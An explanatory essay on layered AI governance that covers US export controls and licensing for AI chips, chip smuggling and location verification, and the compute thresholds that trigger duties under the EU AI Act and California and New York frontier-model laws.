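# Layered governance of AI: compute, software, skilled workforce and technical standards

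## The four layers and how they depend on each other

AI governance is the body of laws, official decisions, standards and company rules that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. No single authority handles all of it, partly because an AI system depends on four layers, and different officials were already in charge of each before AI mattered much. The first layer is compute, which is the chips, servers and data centres that train and run AI, and the processing they deliver. The second is software, above all the trained model, which consists of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The third is the skilled people who design chips, train models and check other people's work. The fourth is technical standards, which are agreed documents that set requirements, test methods or definitions, and are voluntary unless a law or contract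 makes them binding.

These four layers have different rules, institutions and means of enforcement. They also depend on one another, which is easiest to see by following a single product.

### One model, from rented chips to a hospital

Suppose a company in Paris trains a general-purpose AI model and sells a hospital in Lyon a version that checks brain scans for signs of stroke.

The company rents its chips in a data centre in Norway and uses them over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. The chips are American designs, so US export law applies to them even abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency in the US Department of Commerce, makes the rules. Its main tool is the export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item, software or technology to a given country, company or person. The Paris company needs no licence to rent the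 chips. But since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a supplier has needed a licence for chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of processing. The bureau can refuse the licence and penalise a supplier who goes without one, but it has no authority over how well the company's model reads scans.

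The next layer is the skilled workforce. Governments can restrict hiring and access to technology, but they can't take back what an engineer already knows. French authorities can refuse a permit to an engineer the company wants to bring in from Bangalore. If the company had hired her in California, American export law might also have applied, because releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's own country (a "deemed export").

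The finished model falls under software rules. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and these apply even though the chips were in Norway. The European Commission enforces the duties and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The Act also requires AI in sensitive uses, which it classes as high-risk, to be accurate and robust, among other things, but it states these requirements in general terms. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the detail. Their committees can write standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. Any influence they have comes from the law, which presumes that a product built to a recognised standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

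EU law treats stroke-detection software as a medical device, so before selling it the company must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Makers of some products can declare conformity themselves, but this software needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. (In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews such software itself.) If the notified body withholds the certificate, the company cannot lawfully sell the software. National authorities can order the device off the market later if it proves dangerous.

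The International Bar Association's *AI-based medical devices* explains that the AI Act classes a device as high-risk partly because device law already requires a notified body to assess it. The Act's extra duties start on 2 August 2028. The Commission will be able to trim requirements that device law already imposes, but the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* still describes the result as a dual framework.

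Nobody in this chain sees all of it. The bureau in Washington knows about the chips but nothing about the hospital, and the notified body that examines the device may never learn where the company trained the model.

### Where layered thinking comes from

The practice of dividing a technology into layers comes from network engineering. Gasser and Almeida (2017), in *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, cite the Open Systems Interconnection model, a reference design for computer networks from the late 1970s. They explain layering as a form of modularity that reduces the number of interdependencies anyone has to analyse at once.

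Lawyers borrowed the idea of layers for the internet. Benkler (2000), in *From Consumers to Users*, distinguished the physical infrastructure layer (wires, cable, radio spectrum), the logical infrastructure layer (software) and the content layer. He worried that wrong decisions at any of these layers could recreate the mass-media pattern on the internet and turn users from active participants back into an audience. At the physical layer, US regulators in 1997 gave existing television stations new digital spectrum, enough for up to five ordinary channels each, when they could have licensed new broadcasters. At the logical layer, a court banned the distribution of software that unlocked DVDs so that they would play on Linux computers. At the content layer, another court stopped the users of a political forum from pasting in newspaper articles to criticise them. A regulator who watches only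 one layer can therefore miss an important decision at another.

In *The Layers Principle*, Solum and Chung (2004) used the description to advise lawmakers to address a problem at the layer where it arises. They imagined a country that tries to stop online pornography by cutting its physical link to the rest of the internet. The cut also blocks baseball scores and scholarly papers, while people who want pornography get it through a telephone line or satellite. They argued that rules that cross layers always affect innocent uses and miss some of their target.

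By that test, chip controls look like bad law. Officials restrict hardware because of what somebody might do with a model, but withholding a chip prevents useful work, such as reading brain scans, as well as weapons design. Companies can also get around the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, states that the rule is meant to stop them from doing so through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

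But the AI industry is built differently from the internet, which offered many routes around a cut cable. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted business relationships between AI organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and measured how concentrated they were. Compute and hardware was the most concentrated part. It contained 740 companies, but its relationships were as concentrated as if about 18 companies had shared them equally. The equivalent figure for models was about 28, out of 1,204 companies. These figures are based on reported relationships, and the researchers expect that revenue would show more concentration. With so few suppliers, a government has a degree of control over AI's physical layer that it never had over the internet's. Solum and Chung's principle is still a good warning about side effects, but it is a much weaker argument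 for ruling out hardware regulation altogether.

In 2017, Gasser and Almeida proposed an early layered model for governing AI. It has a technical layer of algorithms and data at the bottom, an ethical layer above it, and a social and legal layer on top. For example, an insurer's algorithm that charges women more fails at the ethical layer, however good its code is. They expected standards and principles for algorithms to come first, and national legislation to follow once applications had matured. The model has no separate layer for chips.

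*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) proposes the model closest to Benkler's. It has an infrastructure layer of chips, data centres and cloud platforms, a logical layer of models, software and the protocols that connect them, and a social layer where people and institutions use AI applications. The framework is good for classifying laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, whose main provisions apply to "frontier developers", belongs to the logical layer. The EU AI Act's rules on foundation models also belong there, but most of its high-risk rules belong to the social layer, so the Paris company is subject to the Act at both layers.

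Sabbah and Uziel acknowledge that the largest companies and data do not fit neatly into their layers. These companies buy energy, run data centres, train models and sell applications, and no single domestic or international organisation can follow all of that. Data comes from social activity, is stored in data centres and feeds back into models, so they treat it as a "vertical" that cuts across the layers. The division into compute, software, workforce and standards leaves data without its own layer for much the same reason.

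### Two meanings of "layered"

In all the internet models, the layers are things that somebody governs. "Layered governance" can also mean that the layers are the instruments of governing, ordered from general to specific. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) orders five such instruments this way: laws, standards, standardised assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification.

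The paper follows one requirement, fairness, from top to bottom. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but doesn't specify how. An international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes ways to measure it. Engineers at the standards body IEEE were still drafting a common test procedure. Free toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 already calculate the usual metrics, such as demographic parity, which compares how often different groups get a favourable result. At the bottom, developers assessed their own systems, and few outside schemes could check them. AI incident reporting, the paper's other case, had gaps at every level, starting with the lack of a comprehensive legal duty to report.

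The two meanings of "layer" can be combined, since chips and models can each have laws, standards, tests and certificates. A complaint about a "missing layer" may therefore mean that nobody regulates data centres or that a law on fairness has no matching certificate, and these problems need very different remedies. Some schemes mix the two meanings. In Gasser and Almeida's model, the bottom layer contains algorithms and data, while the upper two contain norms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also uses "layer" for stages that governments build in sequence, with domestic regulation first and bilateral enforcement second.

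Technical standards belong on both sides of the grid. Agarwal and Nene treat them as an instrument for making law precise. Others also try to govern the standards themselves, because whoever writes a standard for connecting systems helps decide which products will work together. Companies and states therefore compete for seats on the bodies that write them.

### Why skilled people are usually missing

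Hardly any of these models has a layer for the people who build AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the conventional division as compute, data and models. In Sabbah and Uziel's social layer, people appear as users. Gasser and Almeida mention computer scientist David Clark's older model of cyberspace, which gives people their own layer, but he meant those who take part in cyberspace. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) lists specialised labour among the things AI capability depends on, but builds his framework from finance, infrastructure, capability and productivity. Cen and colleagues call individual people key parts of the supply chain, yet their unit of analysis is the organisation. Their database has a "talent" label, which their main rankings exclude.

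Layered models that leave out the workforce probably do so because they derive from network engineering, where diagrams show only what carries or transforms data. The law on workers also sits in immigration and employment statutes, separate from laws about AI.

Skilled workers belong among the layers because states restrict and recruit engineers with tools that exist nowhere else in AI policy, and because engineers can carry knowledge across borders when chips and model weights cannot cross them. The rules in the other layers also depend on skilled staff. For example, a legal duty to have an expert check the stroke software works only if there are enough experts. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that notified bodies already doubt that they have the resources to meet new EU deadlines for certifying medical devices. Their association, Team-NB,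 warns in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that authorities may not begin designating assessors under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for authorities to approve the assessors and for the assessors to then assess the devices.

### Dependence, substitution and verification

The links between layers come in three kinds.

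One layer depends on another when its rules need the other layer to work. For example, EU legislators postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems in July 2026 partly because the technical standards were late. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the late standards added to companies' burden.

Substitution means that an actor blocked at one layer gets what it wanted at another. A developer that cannot obtain advanced chips to train a model can download one that someone else trained on such chips and released with open weights, which anyone may copy. Renting the chips abroad is a milder form of substitution, because the developer uses a service in place of a controlled product but stays within the compute layer.

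Verification means using evidence from one layer to apply a rule at another. A regulator can use a cloud provider's records of who rented how many chips, and for how long, to identify customers that have probably trained a model large enough to fall under the rules for models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists such records, identity checks on customers and the classification of computing jobs among the mechanisms governments could use now. These work best on companies that rent chips, because a developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to keep the records.

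## How chips and data centres are controlled

Governments can restrict compute more easily than any other layer, mainly because it consists of large, expensive objects. The usual explanation, set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), is that AI chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and come from a concentrated supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and hide.

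### The four properties in 2026

Companies train and run the largest models on tens of thousands of chips in one place, which makes the work hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time, draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs permits and a large grid connection, and the building shows up on satellite images. An owner might still hide it underground or inside a factory, and nobody can tell from outside whether the machines are training a model or doing other computing.

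Dispersal is probably the bigger problem. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all H100s, they would draw over 550 megawatts, but they might not stand out if they were spread in small batches across many ordinary data centres.

Chips are excludable because whoever has one can stop others from using it, by disconnecting it if necessary. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But when a chip is sold, the power to exclude others passes to the buyer. The government can refuse a licence before the sale, but it can't switch off a chip that a smuggler has already installed. The November 2026 rule on remote access exists because a rule about shipping chips doesn't stop a lawful owner abroad from renting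 them out.

Chips are still easier to measure than engineers' skills. Makers publish the speed and memory of their chips, and inspectors can count the chips. There are no such figures for skill, and citation counts, an obvious substitute, favour older researchers. But measuring chips has become more complicated. A fast processor wastes time if it has to wait for data, so since January 2026 the US chip rules for China have also covered memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory.

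The supply chain has changed the most. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print their finest features. Both rely on American technology, which gives the US government influence over them. But Chinese companies are building their own supply chain. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, an advanced type that US controls were meant to keep out of reach. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). They may have done so despite being worse than Nvidia's, since Chinese buyers had little access to Nvidia's best chips. But the US cannot block sales of Chinese chips within China by refusing an export licence.

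Governments also use these properties for purposes other than denying access. The United States and the EU have each put about $50 billion into subsidies for chipmaking, and both fund public computing centres for researchers who can't afford commercial ones. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (roughly 50,000 of the H200 chips described below). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export licences have more force than any of these measures, because a sale that requires one is illegal without it.

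### A licence for China, step by step

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell its H200, a data-centre chip from 2024, to a cloud company in Shanghai.

An exporter first has to classify the chip. The US government gives controlled products a code, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, identifies 3A090 and 4A090 as the codes for high-performance AI hardware. The first covers chips, and the second covers computers that contain them. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some less powerful chips qualify too, because they pack a lot of processing into a small area. The rules largely exclude gaming chips, although Sastry and colleagues warned that these were becoming powerful enough for the uses the controls were meant to prevent.

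The formula for TPP is short:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest TPP. The TPP formula includes bit length because chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so a maker could otherwise change a chip's score by quoting a different number format.

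Nvidia's specification sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The export rules don't count the speed gained this way. Without sparsity the speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the speed halves but the bit length doubles, so the TPP stays the same.

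The H200's TPP is therefore far above 4,800, and Nvidia needs a licence to send it to China. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. On 15 January it published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that moved some chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table applies these limits to the makers' published specifications.

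| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and it seems to have set the TPP limit just above the MI325X. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, fails on both measures and still faces a presumption of denial.

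The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a chip made in Taiwan must travel through the United States to qualify. If the Shanghai company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the bureau would presume denial because of where the company is headquartered. It would also presume denial if a dealer in a third country wanted to send the chips on to Shanghai.

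Nvidia must then meet a list of conditions, several of which protect American customers. It has to show that the sale won't delay any US order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. The total processing power of the H200s it exports to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the total it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. If American customers had received 800,000 H200s, for example, exports could reach 400,000. (The rule's introduction sets the cap in units and the binding text sets it in TPP, but the result is the same for a single model with fixed specifications.) The H200 allowance will stop growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

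Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips must not go to military or intelligence users or be used for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nvidia must describe the physical security at the Shanghai data centre and obtain the cloud company's procedures for screening its own customers. It must also give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there.

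Finally, before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application states. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a representative sample that it picks from each batch. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another one.

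### Conditions from other layers

Much of this has little to do with hardware. The laboratory test is a form of conformity assessment, which product regulators have used for decades. Customer screening regulates a cloud service. The rule also covers software. Unless the bureau agrees, a cloud provider may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users who weren't disclosed in the licence application. A chip licence can therefore restrict what happens to a model months after the chips arrive.

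These borrowed conditions vary in strength. The laboratory checks a chip's speed and memory, which are the easiest facts in the application to verify. The rule requires only that the laboratory have the necessary expertise, and prescribes no test standard. No independent party has to check the customer's list of remote users or its promise about model weights. Nvidia passes on what the customer tells it. The bureau says it will routinely confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it is hard to see how American officials would check who logs in to a data centre in Shanghai.

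### How many chips get through

Few chips had gone through the new procedure by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had nevertheless pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

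In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000 chips. James reported that their American licences allowed far more, perhaps 100,000 chips per company. But Beijing had been blocking imports and had only begun to allow them. Most of the licensed chips also had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that they had to stay in Hong Kong, and that the city lacked the electricity to run them.

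Smugglers seem to have moved many more chips than the 20,000 delivered under licence by August. Tavenner gives an estimate of over 450,000 in two years in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A fair comparison between the smuggled and licensed chips would also have to allow for differences between chip models.

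Such estimates start from the more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, which together give a minimum. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the usual method, in which a shell company in an unrestricted country buys the chips and sends them on. In one case, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to estimate undetected smuggling.

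Most of the uncertainty comes from that last step. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. If investigators knew of 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 in the first case and 500,000 in the second. The figure of 450,000 is good evidence that smuggling is a large problem, but it is a rough estimate rather than a count.

China's share of the world's computing power is also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled public information on about 500 machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. But they estimated that their list captured only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have reason not to disclose machines that use restricted chips. The figures also predate the H200 sales and much of the recent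 growth in Chinese chips. They suggest a large American lead in early 2025 but can't show how much of it was due to export controls.

### Checking where a chip is

American officials usually cannot track a chip after it leaves the exporter. It may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional visits to customers. Many researchers and members of Congress want to add location checks, and the method they discuss most is a timed signal, or "ping".

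To check where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a message over the internet and measures how long the reply takes. The reply needs a cryptographic signature that only this chip can produce, since otherwise another machine could answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back in that time.

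Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Singapore but has moved them to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would never get a reply from them in less than 38 milliseconds, while a chip in the same city could reply in one or two. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer. This is why the think tank IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers timing replies harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. IAPS also found that companies could probably add this check through software alone, and fairly cheaply.

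This lack of precision would make pings a particularly poor way to check that the licensed H200s stay in Hong Kong. Central Hong Kong is only about 30 kilometres from Shenzhen, on the mainland. A signal needs 0.3 milliseconds to cover the extra distance there and back, and ordinary network delays could easily hide that.

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically, and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, varying the assumptions about cost and smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. He added that pings have serious limitations, that inspections are a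 useful supplement, and that nobody can know how much smuggling either would deter. The simulations are strong evidence about relative cost, but they can't show how well smugglers would adapt.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals little anyway, since a chip in Singapore might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The feasibility argument now looks weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the tracking bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately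 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The argument about location seems right to me as a limit on tracking, because pings can help find stolen or diverted chips, but someone still has to find out who is using the rest.

Members of both chambers introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that it would cost the government $12 million through 2031.

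In June its House sponsor offered a version for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule requiring a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The term would cover on-site audits, pings, and regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. But the text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a device that disables chips in the wrong place, or any physical change to the hardware. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

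The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, before either chamber had voted on it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The bureau already presumes that it will deny export licences for the B200, but it can change that policy by itself, as it did for the H200 in January, and a statutory ban would remove that discretion.

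### Do the controls preserve a lead?

The case for the controls is that AI developers depend heavily on buying more chips. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the processing a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, the compute used to train a leading model grew about 16-fold, and better chips explained only a factor of two. Most of the rest came from spending more on larger clusters. By this reasoning, a country that can't buy more chips should fall behind quickly. It should also struggle to serve customers, because companies use most of their AI compute to run models after training them.

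Critics reply that Chinese companies have other ways to get compute, including smuggling and foreign data centres, and that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. These are good reasons to doubt that the controls can stop Chinese AI development, but they don't show that the controls have no effect. Companies wouldn't pay smugglers for chips they could easily buy at home. Tang and Tran judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) that H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of compute in the short term, which implies that they had one.

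Others think the controls weaken America's position in the long run by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. Chinese chipmakers get customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and they can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Sastry and colleagues cite the view that Washington acted too early and should have kept China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate. They also note that China responded with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Defenders of the US controls usually reply that Beijing was trying to become self-sufficient long before the first broad controls of October 2022.

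If Chinese companies were turning to domestic chips only because they couldn't get American ones, they should have started buying American chips again once the January rule made H200 sales legal. Instead, Beijing restricted imports of the chips, and Tang and Tran found no sign that the sales were changing its push for self-reliance. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that selling H200s now will keep China dependent on Nvidia. It is much weaker evidence about the original decision to restrict sales, because four years of restrictions may have persuaded Beijing that it could never rely on American suppliers, and resuming sales wouldn't undo that.

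The controls have probably made advanced chips scarcer in China, but nobody has shown how many months of lead the US has gained, or how much the controls have sped up Chinese chipmakers' progress. Both will depend heavily on the machines those chipmakers can get. Another part of the defence bill, the MATCH Act, would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the act, but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies can currently export to China.

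## Training compute as the test for which models are regulated

Export controls limit how much computing a company can do. Several laws on AI models instead place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which also covered large clusters, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That December, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25. Biden's order is no longer in force, and the Trump administration withdrew an export category for model weights that also used 10^26. But California and New York have since put the 10^26 threshold into law.

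The number of operations used in training gives a rough indication of a model's capability because larger training runs tend to produce better models. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that language models get better at predicting text by a predictable amount as developers increase model size, training data and compute. Better prediction usually brings broader skills too, although nobody can say in advance exactly which ones.

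### Counting the operations

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

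Suppose the Paris company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in California.

The company could also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 84 days to train this model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method, as long as the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. Unlike the export rules' TPP, which multiplies by bit length, the guidelines count all operations equally, so a company can't lower its total by training with shorter numbers.

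The Commission likes training compute as a measure because it combines a model's size and its training data in one number. In the guidelines' examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Training another model less than a sixth of that size took more, 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer used about eleven times as much text.

The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the Paris model used 40 billion of its 400 billion, N would be 40 billion, and the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24.

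### What each threshold triggers

The lower of the EU's two thresholds, 10^23 operations, comes from non-binding guidelines and helps a company work out whether its model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech, for example, would exceed this threshold but would not count as general-purpose, because it can do only one thing.

The higher threshold, 10^25, is set in the AI Act, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change it. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider also loses the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

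*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, since the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for these models by October, according to the European Parliament.

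California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places further duties on those with high revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally used different tests, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

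| Law | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Usually more than 10^23 operations, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | All of the above, and notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
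| California SB 53, frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | All of the above, and publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | California's two tests | Largely California's duties, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement and help pay for a new oversight office |

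Both state laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original Act set them ten times higher. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks these two could be prime targets.

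The Paris company would therefore have to notify the Commission about its model and assess the risks. The same model would trigger none of these duties in California or New York, however capable it was and however much the company earned, because their threshold is about 2.8 times the compute used to train it.

### Models built on other models

After the first training run, developers usually train the model further. They fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good attempts at problems. The EU and both states count the compute used for this later training toward the developer's total.

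The calculation is harder when a different company modifies the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that company usually becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk.

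Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25. In the EU, the second company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission, because it has used more than a third of the original model's training compute (about 2.7 × 10^25). California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26, but neither company has reached that threshold alone, so the law probably covers neither.

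The EU's rule can also miss a modified model whose total training compute is above the threshold of 10^25 operations. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second company modifies it with another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the second company doesn't count as a provider, because its changes took less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's model was below the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third. Adapting a model to read brain scans would normally take far less.

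### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute before it has a model to test, because it has to reserve chips before a large training run and so knows roughly how many operations the run will take. The European Commission therefore expects companies to make an estimate before they start training. If the estimate is over 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, which gives regulators time to ask questions before anybody can use the model.

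Comparing a compute estimate with a cloud provider's records, where they exist, is also much quicker than testing what a model can do. Those tests require specialists, who may take weeks and can disagree about the results.

The threshold is also hard to contest. A company can argue to the Commission that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding 10^25 floating-point operations, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to exempt.

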